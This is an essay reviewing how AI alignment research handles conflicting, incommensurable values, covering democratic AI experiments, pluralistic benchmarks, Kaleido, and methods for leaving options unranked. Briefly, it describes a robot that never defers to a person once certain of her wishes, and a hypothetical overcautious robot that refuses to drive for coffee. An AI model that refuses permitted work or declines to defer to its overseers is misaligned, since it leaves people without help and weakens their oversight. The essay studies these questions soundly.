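Gabriel considers three ways for people with different beliefs to choose principles fairly. They could look for principles, such as human rights, that people already support for different reasons. They could ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Or they could use voting and discussion, with help from social choice theory, which studies how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision.

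Gabriel writes that "despite the existence of value pluralism", most people agree that everyone deserves some protection from violence. Gabriel uses "value pluralism" here to mean that people hold different values, which is closer to Rawls's reasonable disagreement than to Berlin's thesis.

Some of the paper still resembles Berlin's work. Gabriel doubts that any single moral theory captures the whole truth, and lists love, justice, freedom and equality among the things whose value markets fail to capture. Human rights play a similar role in the paper to Berlin's minimum of shared values, although Gabriel bases them on agreement and Berlin based his minimum on what people need to live together.

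But Gabriel does not discuss whether these values have a common measure, and a fair procedure may still need one. People behind the veil might decide that AI should bring the greatest benefit to whoever is worst off. Suppose one group is free but hungry, and another is well fed but has no political rights. Deciding which group is worse off requires comparing liberty with material welfare, and the principle includes no method for doing that.

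### A rule that won votes

Koster and colleagues worked in mechanism design, a branch of economics in which economists look for rules under which people pursuing their own interests will produce a good result. They asked how to share wealth that people have created together.

Groups of four played ten rounds of an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players then decided how many of their coins to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A rule divided the fund among the players.

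The researchers began with three rules from political philosophy. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule, for which they cite Robert Nozick, gives each player 1.6 times their contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule, for which they cite Ronald Dworkin, pays players according to the share of their coins they contributed, so starting with more coins brings no advantage.

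Suppose a rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while three poorer players have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the rules divide it as follows:

| Rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule had a drawback. Under strict egalitarianism, contributions fell over time because players could benefit from what others put in without contributing themselves. The libertarian rule left large inequalities in place. Under liberal egalitarianism, rich players in unequal groups did not learn to contribute more, which left less for everyone.

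To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks to imitate human players. Each simulated player tended to vote for the rule that paid it more relative to its starting coins, because this had best predicted how real people voted. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train an AI to divide the fund in a way that won as many simulated votes as possible. Finally, new groups of people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play again.

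The AI's rule won 66.2% of 776 votes against strict egalitarianism and 60.8% of 740 against the libertarian rule. Against liberal egalitarianism, it won only 54.5% of 1,744 votes, and 47.4% in the most unequal groups. It also won 62.4% of votes against 61 human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

The winning rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, but it did not simply favour the poorer majority, and it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. The researchers trained another version on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, that version gave most of the money to the three poorer players. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone ended up worse off, and 57.2% of voters preferred the original rule.

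A vote for a rule is weak evidence about how people balance liberty and equality. In an earlier draft, Koster and colleagues reported that the best predictor of a player's vote, by a wide margin, was which rule the player thought would benefit them individually. Views about which rule was fairer also predicted votes, but less strongly.

The game's design also avoids Berlin's problem, because all gains and losses are in coins. Someone who loses out under one rule could in principle receive exact compensation, which Berlin thought impossible for many losses of liberty. He and Williams accepted that simple public rules are best for some policy questions, and dividing coins in a game may well be one of them.

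Koster and colleagues worry more about the "tyranny of the majority". They suggest that developers could add protections for minorities to the system's objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy. This would help people who lose votes, but not with a conflict of values that doesn't divide people. The group's later paper, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), reviews the use of similar methods to design auctions and tax policies.

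### Principles chosen by the public

Huang and colleagues used Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that trains a model to follow a written list of principles. Anthropic normally chooses the principles itself. For this experiment, 1,002 American adults suggested principles and voted on each other's suggestions through Polis, an online platform for public consultation. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

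They did not simply take the statements with the most votes. They used the voting patterns to sort people into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying together the groups' levels of support:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

A statement that everyone in group A and half of group B supported would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723, so this statement would fail even if group A were so large that an overwhelming majority overall supported it. No statement could qualify unless at least 72% of each group agreed with it.

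*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. Votes do decide the outcome, but the process protects a dissenting group much better than an ordinary majority vote would.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their principles. The models did equally well in tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the one with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Surprisingly, it was slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two or three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an objective and impartial chatbot, which won't necessarily repeat the public's own opinions.

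Huang and colleagues base their theory on social choice, which adds up preferences, and deliberative theory, which emphasises discussing the reasons for them. They present Polis as a way to combine the two, though participants could not discuss the statements with each other. They take from Gabriel the idea that people may accept the result of a fair process even if they dislike some of the principles. They also cite *Value Kaleidoscope* for its contribution to "preference plurality", although that paper is mainly about values.

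The scoring method accounts for disagreement between groups, but it cannot detect conflict between two principles that both groups support. Under the public's list, the model should be as "unbiased and objective as possible" and should also choose the response that is "most friendly". If someone shares a dull first novel and asks whether it is any good, the model may not be able to be both objective and friendly. This conflict would remain even if every participant had voted for both principles.

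Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tackle conflicts between principles, "leaving the question of trade-offs up to the model", and say that such choices will need much more human input. They also gave every principle equal weight, although some probably matter more to people than others. Of the three democratic AI papers, theirs comes closest to Berlin's subject, but they treat conflicts between principles as unfinished work rather than as a fact about values.

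### Statements that a group can accept

Bakker and colleagues studied disagreement about political questions, such as whether to renationalise the railways. In total, 3,211 people in the UK took part in small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion, and a language model used the group's opinions to write 16 possible statements. A second model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement. The system combined these predictions into a group score for each statement and chose the statement with the highest score.

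Participants preferred the best of the model's statements to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time. In 41% of the rounds that began with a divided group, the model produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also reflected what particular people had written. When the researchers secretly left someone's opinion out, that person's agreement was about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

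One published example shows what agreement can leave out. Two people thought speed limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. A third wanted lower limits generally, to reduce pollution and deaths. The model's statement called the current limits appropriate and recommended stricter enforcement near schools and more education about the effects of driving fast. That may be a sensible compromise, but it doesn't mention that keeping the limits might mean dirtier air and more deaths. Berlin thought people should acknowledge such a loss even when they had chosen correctly.

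Bakker and colleagues take their method of combining scores from welfare economics, and assume "for simplicity" that people's preferences are "cardinal and comparable". This means that the numbers measure how strongly people agree, and that one person's six out of seven counts for as much as another's. Economists have long argued about this assumption, but it concerns comparisons between people, whereas Berlin's question about liberty and equality would arise even for one person. Someone torn between the two might give a statement the same score, a four, as someone with no interest in the subject.

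### Do any papers hold a similar view without citing him?

None of the three democratic AI papers argues that values lack a common measure, and their experiments do not depend on it. A utilitarian could use all three methods, treating votes and ratings as evidence of what makes people happy. Gabriel accepts that there are several important values but leaves open whether they can all be measured on one scale.

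*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* comes much closer to Berlin because it argues from incommensurable values, though it relies on MacAskill for the claim. VALUEFLOW (2026) takes its definition of value pluralism from Elinor Mason's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which describes pluralism as a view about values themselves. *Value Kaleidoscope* probably drew on the same article. Researchers can get a good account of the idea there without reading Berlin, although a definition alone does not commit them to a method that respects it.

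Johnson and colleagues' study of GPT-3 cites Berlin, so it does not belong with these papers, but it cites him only for the political pluralism that it sets aside.

### Ninety-four papers on value alignment

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, published in August 2026, Smart and colleagues read 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values, and answered a set of questions about each one. They found that:

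- 79% did not define or describe values
- 82% let preferences stand in for values, while 9% used principles
- 90% treated values as measurable
- 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly
- 91% did not say which group's values a model should follow.

In a typical study, people or other AI models choose the better of two answers, and the researchers treat these choices as information about human values. Smart and colleagues object that this reduces complicated ideas to a series of binary choices. They trace the practice to the economic theory of revealed preference, which holds that people's choices show what they want.

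The way Smart and colleagues found papers probably raised some of these figures. They started with four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them, and read the most cited ones first. Three of the four have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so many papers that cite them probably use preferences. They admit that the 87% is unsurprising, since utility maximisation is built into RLHF. The sample also ends in 2024 and favours papers that had time to gather citations, so it can include only early work on pluralistic alignment.

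The answers are also less reliable than the paper suggests. Two of the researchers read each paper, and the text reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the published figures for the individual questions average only about 70%. Agreement was good on whether papers treated values as measurable (89%), relied on preferences or principles (86%) and used utility maximisation (84%), but lower on whether they defined values at all (75%).

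The readers agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper was monist or pluralist. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.22, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. We therefore can't tell from the review how many alignment papers are monist.

The wording of the question may be part of the problem. It defined monism as the view that value has a single dimension, and pluralism as the view that it has several, "which cannot be flattened". Many alignment papers score a model separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then add the scores together. Such a paper starts with two dimensions but flattens them into one, so two careful readers could easily give different answers.

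A similar problem affects the review's treatment of Schwartz, a psychologist who argues that people everywhere share a fixed set of basic values. When these values conflict, people rank some above others. Smart and colleagues call this theory "ultimately monistic" because of the ranking. Berlin rejected a single ranking that holds for everyone in every case, but he accepted that people have to set priorities, so someone who usually puts loyalty before ambition is not a monist in his sense.

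Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who aligns models by optimising preferences must believe in value monism, among other things. This does not follow, because a pluralist can rank options too. A developer who records only people's choices loses the reasons behind them. This is a strong objection to using preferences in place of values, but it does not show that the field has adopted monism.

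They extend their criticism to what they call the "pluralist turn", including Sorensen and colleagues' *Roadmap* and Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Plurality of value pluralism and AI value alignment* (2024). They argue that recent work on pluralistic alignment is still rooted in economics. This is a fair description of methods that divide people into groups and learn each group's preferences, but it is less fair to ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*, which lists the values for and against an act without asking anyone to choose.

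Smart and colleagues turn instead to anthropology, especially the work of David Graeber, and recommend studying values in the societies where people hold them. They do not cite Berlin, who could have helped with their definition of pluralism. It treats values as both plural and "culturally relative", which are different claims. If one society cared only about honour and another only about piety, values would vary between cultures, but nobody in either society would have to choose between two ultimate ends.

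Berlin would have disputed the word "relative", and his objection matters for the research Smart and colleagues recommend. Even if an anthropologist described in detail how a community treats its women or minorities, a developer would still have to decide whether a model should go along with that treatment.

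## Can the methods represent values that have no common measure?

The methods can represent such values only in part. A model can list several values, and a benchmark can score each one separately, without assuming that they share a common measure. People usually make that assumption when they have to choose the best option, because the standard way to choose is to add up the scores. Since 2025, several researchers have worked on ways for a system to leave two options unranked. They have made progress, but none has fully settled what the system should do next.

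### What the three targets assume

In the *Roadmap*, Sorensen and colleagues define each of their targets formally. For a question x, they distinguish reasonable answers from correct ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority accepts it. The Overton window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x).

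A monist can accept this definition. A utilitarian may think that only one answer about an inheritance tax is right, but still want a model to give the others because she can't prove her case to everyone. The definition can also leave out a conflict that Berlin would see. The woman who moves her father into a care home against his wishes has the agreement of everyone she consults. If an overwhelming majority would agree too, the move counts as the correct answer and the father's loss of liberty as a drawback of it, so the model has no reasonable alternatives to present.

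A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value or a school of thought, and gives an answer that follows from the attribute. Sorensen and colleagues note that a hard moral question may have only one faithful answer once the ethical framework is chosen. Whoever chooses the framework has then already settled the conflict between values. But their definition also allows several attributes at once. If a user asks for an answer that reflects both liberty and equality, the conflict remains, and the definition does not specify what being faithful to both would mean.

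A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Two towns could both split 60 to 40 for liberty over equality, even if everyone in the first is sure of their answer and everyone in the second is torn and picks one only because the survey requires it. A model that matched the first town would also match the second, though only people in the second face Berlin's problem.

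So none of the three definitions depends on Berlin's thesis, though all are compatible with it. An Overton-pluralistic answer about the inheritance tax could explain what each policy gives up, but the definition doesn't require it to.

### What the benchmarks add up

The *Roadmap* also proposes three kinds of benchmark. Sorensen and colleagues call a benchmark monistic if it has one objective and pluralistic if it measures several separately. This is a weaker sense of "pluralistic" than Berlin's, since a utilitarian might also want several measurements.

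Their multi-objective benchmark looks for Pareto improvements. One model is a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The same arithmetic works for single replies, which are easier to picture. Suppose someone asks a friend for an opinion of his dull first novel, and a researcher scores three possible replies:

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness |
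| --- | --- | --- |
| A (blunt) | 3 | 1 |
| B (gentle) | 1 | 3 |
| C (vague) | 1 | 2 |

B is a Pareto improvement on C because it is equally honest and kinder. Neither A nor B is a Pareto improvement on the other, so both belong to the Pareto set, or frontier. The benchmark ranks the whole set at the top. This comparison is compatible with Berlin because it only requires an order within each value, without setting how much kindness a point of honesty is worth.

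A Pareto set can be large, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that users may want a commensurating function, a rule that combines the scores into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum:

f = w₁o₁ + … + wₙoₙ

Here each o is a score on one objective and each w is its weight. With weights of 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for kindness, A beats B by 2.2 to 1.8. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin. Sorensen and colleagues want benchmarks to report the separate scores too, so anyone can see the trade-off and propose a different one. This improves on ordinary alignment training, which often hides such trade-offs in raters' vague preferences or in the mix of training data.

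A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can follow many such functions. It steers the model to each function in turn and adds up the results:

total = Σ f(M_f)

M_f is the model steered to the function f. With the two weightings above, a model that always gives the blunt reply scores 2.2 + 1.8 = 4.0. A model that switches to the gentle reply when kindness has the larger weight scores 2.2 + 2.2 = 4.4.

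Sorensen and colleagues admit that these benchmarks, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable. They conflict with Berlin because a weighted sum fixes how much of one value makes up for a loss of another. If honesty has a weight of 0.6 and kindness 0.4, one point of honesty is always worth 1.5 points of kindness.

Offering users many weightings only gives them a choice of common measures. A user could change the weights for every case, which would be close to what Berlin recommended. But she would then make the judgement herself, and the function would only record it.

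The third kind of benchmark combines ratings from a jury of people. Each juror gives a response a number j, and a welfare function turns the numbers into one score:

w_α = ((j₁^(1−α) + … + jₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

The parameter α sets how much the benchmark penalises inequality between jurors. Suppose one juror gives response P a 9 and another gives it a 1, while both give response Q a 4. At α = 0 the function is an ordinary average, and P wins by 5 to 4. At α = 0.5 the two responses tie. At α = 1 the function is a geometric mean, and Q wins by 4 to 3. As α rises further, each response's score approaches that of its least satisfied juror, so P's score falls towards 1. Sorensen and colleagues call the two extremes utilitarian and Rawlsian.

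The parameter addresses only fairness between people. A juror torn between honesty and kindness must still reduce both to a single number before the formula applies. This approach therefore also assumes that values have a common measure, as Sorensen and colleagues concede.

### How does Kaleido reach a verdict?

Kaleido, the model from *Value Kaleidoscope*, is meant to list values and not to make judgements, but Sorensen and colleagues also give a rule for turning its list into a verdict:

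V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

For an act a, R(v|a) is the relevance of an entry v, and V(v|a) is its valence, meaning whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either. The sum runs over every entry on the list. One of their examples is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, which honesty opposes and the friend's well-being supports. With invented scores, the calculation might look like this:

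| | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Friend's well-being | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.73** | **0.80** | **0.17** |

The shares of the total are 43% for the lie, 47% against it and 10% for "either", so the verdict is narrowly against it. If the relevance of the friend's well-being rose to 0.95, the verdict would favor the lie.

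The rule puts honesty and well-being on one scale and weights them by relevance. That weighting is questionable even for a monist, because relevance is about whether a consideration bears on an act, not how much it should count. When a starving man steals bread, the baker's property rights are clearly relevant, but that doesn't make them as important as the man's life.

The sum also depends on how finely Kaleido divides its list. For driving at a road's maximum speed, one published list has one entry in favour (efficiency) and six against. Three of the six are rule-following, law-abiding behaviour and a duty to follow traffic laws. Kaleido filters out repetitive entries but kept all three of these, so much the same consideration would enter the sum three times.

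Sorensen and colleagues can fairly reply that the sum is optional and the values stay visible. A user can see how much honesty counted against the lie, and can set that weight to zero if she thinks honesty doesn't matter here. In the example, the verdict would then be 80% in favour of lying.

Kaleido's scores also change with the situation. When the researchers added to "Leticia kisses Marco" that Marco was sick, health became relevant and counted against the kiss. When they added instead that he didn't agree, consent counted against it. Scores that depend on the situation are closer to Berlin's view than a fixed weighting is.

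The researchers tested the rule on four collections of moral judgements. On two, it was right 78% and 75% of the time, while always guessing the most common answer would have been right about 50% of the time. On the other two, it did barely better than such guessing. The rule therefore captures something about how people judge, though Delphi, which had been trained on such judgements, did better on all four.

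The spread of the output, measured by entropy, is also useful. Entropy is low when nearly all the weight falls on one label and high when the labels are evenly balanced. In the lying example it is about 1.37 bits, out of a possible 1.58. Without honesty it falls to 0.92.

Kaleido is less certain, as measured by entropy, about ambiguous scenarios and controversial norms, although nobody trained it to recognise them. High entropy can therefore help a developer find cases that a person should review, but the developer cannot tell from entropy alone why it is high. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, points out that entropy can be high because the options have no common measure, because they are equally good or because the system lacks information. A developer who wants to find Berlin's kind of conflict needs to distinguish the first cause from the other two.

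### The small improvement test

Raz's argument about careers in music and law is an example of the small improvement test, which distinguishes options that nobody can rank from options that are tied. For example, a thoughtful person might prefer neither the blunt reply A (3,1) nor the gentle reply B (1,3). If A is made slightly more honest, becoming A+ (3.1,1), and the person still prefers neither A+ nor B, then A and B were not tied, because even a small improvement would break a tie.

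A weighted sum can't reproduce this pattern, as a comparison with equal weights of 0.5 shows:

| Comparison | The person | Weighted sum | Pareto comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Unranked | Tie, 2 to 2 | Unranked |
| A+ and B | Unranked | A+ wins, 2.05 to 2 | Unranked |

Other fixed weights don't help, because they make either A or B the winner from the start.

The Pareto comparison matches the person's judgment here, but it leaves far too many pairs unranked. For example, reply D (10, 2.9) is much more honest than B and almost as kind. Most people would prefer D, but the Pareto comparison doesn't rank it above B because B is a tenth of a point kinder. Wang gives the more dramatic example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

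The Pareto comparison also fails to identify ties. Wang describes a shopper choosing between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. If she is indifferent, adding a little apple to the first bundle should make her prefer it. The Pareto comparison leaves the bundles unranked before and after the addition, because the second still has more oranges.

Incommensurable values are therefore different from incomparable options. Honesty and kindness may have no common measure, yet D can still be clearly better than B. Two options are incomparable only if neither is better and they are not equal. Wang, however, calls such options incommensurable, while Chang would say that some of them are "on a par".

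The distinction narrows the problem that *The Specification Trap* raises, that there are no correct weights. The lack of correct weights doesn't affect the choice between D and B, because any sensible weighting favours D, but it does matter when sensible weightings favour different options.

### Attempts to leave options unranked

Wang proposes an AI agent that contains several reward models, each with slightly different weights, and ranks two options only if all the models agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who think options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one.

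Suppose one reward model gives honesty a weight of 0.4 and another gives it 0.6, with the rest going to kindness. The first scores the gentle reply B at 2.2 and the blunt reply A at 1.8, and the second reverses those scores, so the agent treats the choice as hard. A+ scores 1.84 in the first model and 2.26 in the second. The models still rank the two replies in opposite orders, so the agent passes the small improvement test. Both models score D above B, so the agent also avoids the main fault of the Pareto comparison.

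Wang offers this as a conceptual exploration and has not built it. A developer would still have to choose the range of weights, and the range creates a sharp boundary. Once the blunt reply's honesty score rises above 4, both models rank it higher and the choice stops being hard, though a person's judgement would probably change more gradually. On Berlin's view, the range should also vary from case to case.

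Still, the proposal allows for incommensurability, because it does not assume that one set of weights is correct but unknown. Wang stresses that ethics experts could be certain about values, agree on them completely, and also agree that no precise weighting is the right one.

The data usually used to teach an agent people's values also hide incomparability, because raters have to pick one of two answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that some of these choices reflect stable preferences, while others reflect no underlying preference.

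Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, work out what follows from forcing people to choose. They model a torn person as having two utility functions, which she combines with a weight that varies a little each time. When she has to choose between replies A and B, she picks A if she gives honesty more than half the weight and B if she gives it less, so her choice can change from one day to the next. If one reply scored higher on both utility functions, she would pick it every time.

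A system that assumes a person has a single utility function will treat reversals in her choices as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues study this with an assistance game in which a robot can carry out a proposed action, do nothing or defer to the person. They prove that if the robot is certain about what she wants and thinks she makes mistakes, deferring to her is never its best action. Forced choices can therefore lead a robot not to defer to a person who is perfectly rational.

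Their remedy is to let people report that they can't choose, and to learn several utility functions instead of one. In a simulation, they recovered two hidden utility functions from 100 choices among 60 options, apart from differences of scale that don't affect the choices. They also prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than the robot's other actions. If the person makes mistakes, this can hold only if the robot is uncertain about what she wants, and even then it depends on the case.

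The remedy relies on people knowing what they mean by "I can't choose". They might be torn, or they might find the two options too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues distinguish these cases mathematically, but Wang doubts that ordinary raters could do so reliably. Asking again with one option slightly improved might help, though it would make the data more expensive to collect.

Benavoli and colleagues use a fixed priority for instructions to shut down. The robot must obey the instruction first, and considers its task only when choosing between actions that obey. Berlin and Williams denied that any such rule could settle every conflict between values. Benavoli and colleagues also recognize that a fixed priority is difficult to apply widely. A robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive out for coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal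 accident. They think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear.

A newer method, from November 2026, leaves answers unranked during training. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, train language models on tasks where automatic checks test several requirements. Suppose a model writes three programs:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
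| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 2 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Program 1 is a Pareto improvement on program 3, and program 2 is unranked against both. If a developer treated "unranked" as "tied", program 1 would equal program 2 and program 2 would equal program 3. Programs 1 and 3 would then also be equal, even though program 1 is better. This is the small improvement test again, with program 1 as the improved version of program 3.

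Their method, POLPO, considers every complete ranking that puts program 1 above program 3. There are three of these, with program 2 first, second or last. Training raises their combined probability, which simplifies to:

P(1 above 3) = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₃))

Here s₁ and s₃ are scores that depend on how likely the model is to write each program. The score for program 2 no longer appears, so the model learns from the clear improvement without any instruction about how program 2 compares.

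The gains on practical tasks were modest. On short Python problems, a small model trained with POLPO passed every test 44.7% of the time, compared with 42.5% for one trained on the share of tests passed. For a larger model, the figures were 67.9% and 66.6%. On one set of instructions with several constraints, POLPO satisfied every constraint 61.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for the share-based method. But a simpler method that used the same Pareto comparisons reached 61.0%, so most of that gain seems to come from the comparisons rather than POLPO's formula.

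A controlled programming task shows more clearly that a high average can hide failure on a single check. Partway through training, models trained on the share of checks passed were passing 98% of 60 checks on average, but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular check. Models trained with POLPO had a 99% chance of passing it. A system trained on an average score for several values could neglect one of them in the same way.

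A good enough program can pass every test, but Berlin denied that any outcome could fully satisfy both liberty and equality. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that POLPO learns nothing from a group of answers in which none is a Pareto improvement on another. It therefore cannot learn when every answer involves a different sacrifice, as in the conflicts that concerned Berlin.

Ordinary language models can also discuss a hard choice and, as Wang accepts, describe it as hard. But they may fail to detect when the information they have doesn't determine a ranking. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested four models on questions about bundles of items. Suppose a traveller ranks Lisbon first, then Barcelona, Rome and Oslo. This ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather visit Lisbon and Oslo together or Barcelona and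 Rome together.

On questions of this kind, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this choice rested on an assumption. Adding an explicit "not enough information" option helped on some tasks, but on one it led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to pick that option even when the information given was enough to determine the answer.

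The models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The test also concerns missing information, since the traveller may have a firm but unstated preference. But the models applied a fixed priority rule when they lacked that information, which suggests that they would do badly with values that have no fixed order.

### What happens when the system must act?

A system that leaves A and B unranked still has to reply to the friend. Wang considers three options: the system can hand the choice to a person, pick at random, or resolve the conflict by changing its own priorities.

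Handing the choice to people works well when they have time to make it. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers. They identified the policies that could not be improved in one respect without getting worse in another, and let policymakers choose among those. This approach would work badly in a self-driving car, where a driver might have to take over repeatedly at dangerous moments.

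Picking at random is quick, and Wang thinks it is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona. It seems wrong for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang thinks people resolve such choices through deliberation that changes what they care about. According to Wang, no current AI system can revise its objectives in this way, and a system that could do so might move away from the goals people gave it.

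In the assistance game, the robot may take no action when its options are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues expect that learning several utility functions will also make the robot more uncertain, so it will defer more often. But taking no action can still favor one value over another. If a content moderation system does nothing whenever it can't rank leaving a post up against deleting it, the post stays up, which favors free expression in every such case.

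A model trained with POLPO still produces an answer when the possible answers are incomparable. Training does not specify how to rank these answers, but the model assigns each one some probability, so in practice it produces some more often than others. It may therefore settle a conflict between values in a way that nobody chose.

Berlin and Williams also suggest looking more closely at the case. If the friend is about to pay a printer for 500 copies of his novel, honesty probably matters more than it would if he had written it only for his grandchildren. A system could take this into account without changing its objectives. Wang might reply that the choice was then never really hard, and Berlin accepted that such reasoning does not always settle the choice. Kaleido does a little of this, since its scores change with the situation, but it still adds them up.

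Whichever reply the system gives, it can also acknowledge what the choice gave up if it keeps separate scores for honesty and kindness, which the totals of 2.2 and 1.8 don't show. For example, a system that chose the blunt reply could acknowledge that the reply would hurt the friend, and that this mattered even if honesty was right.
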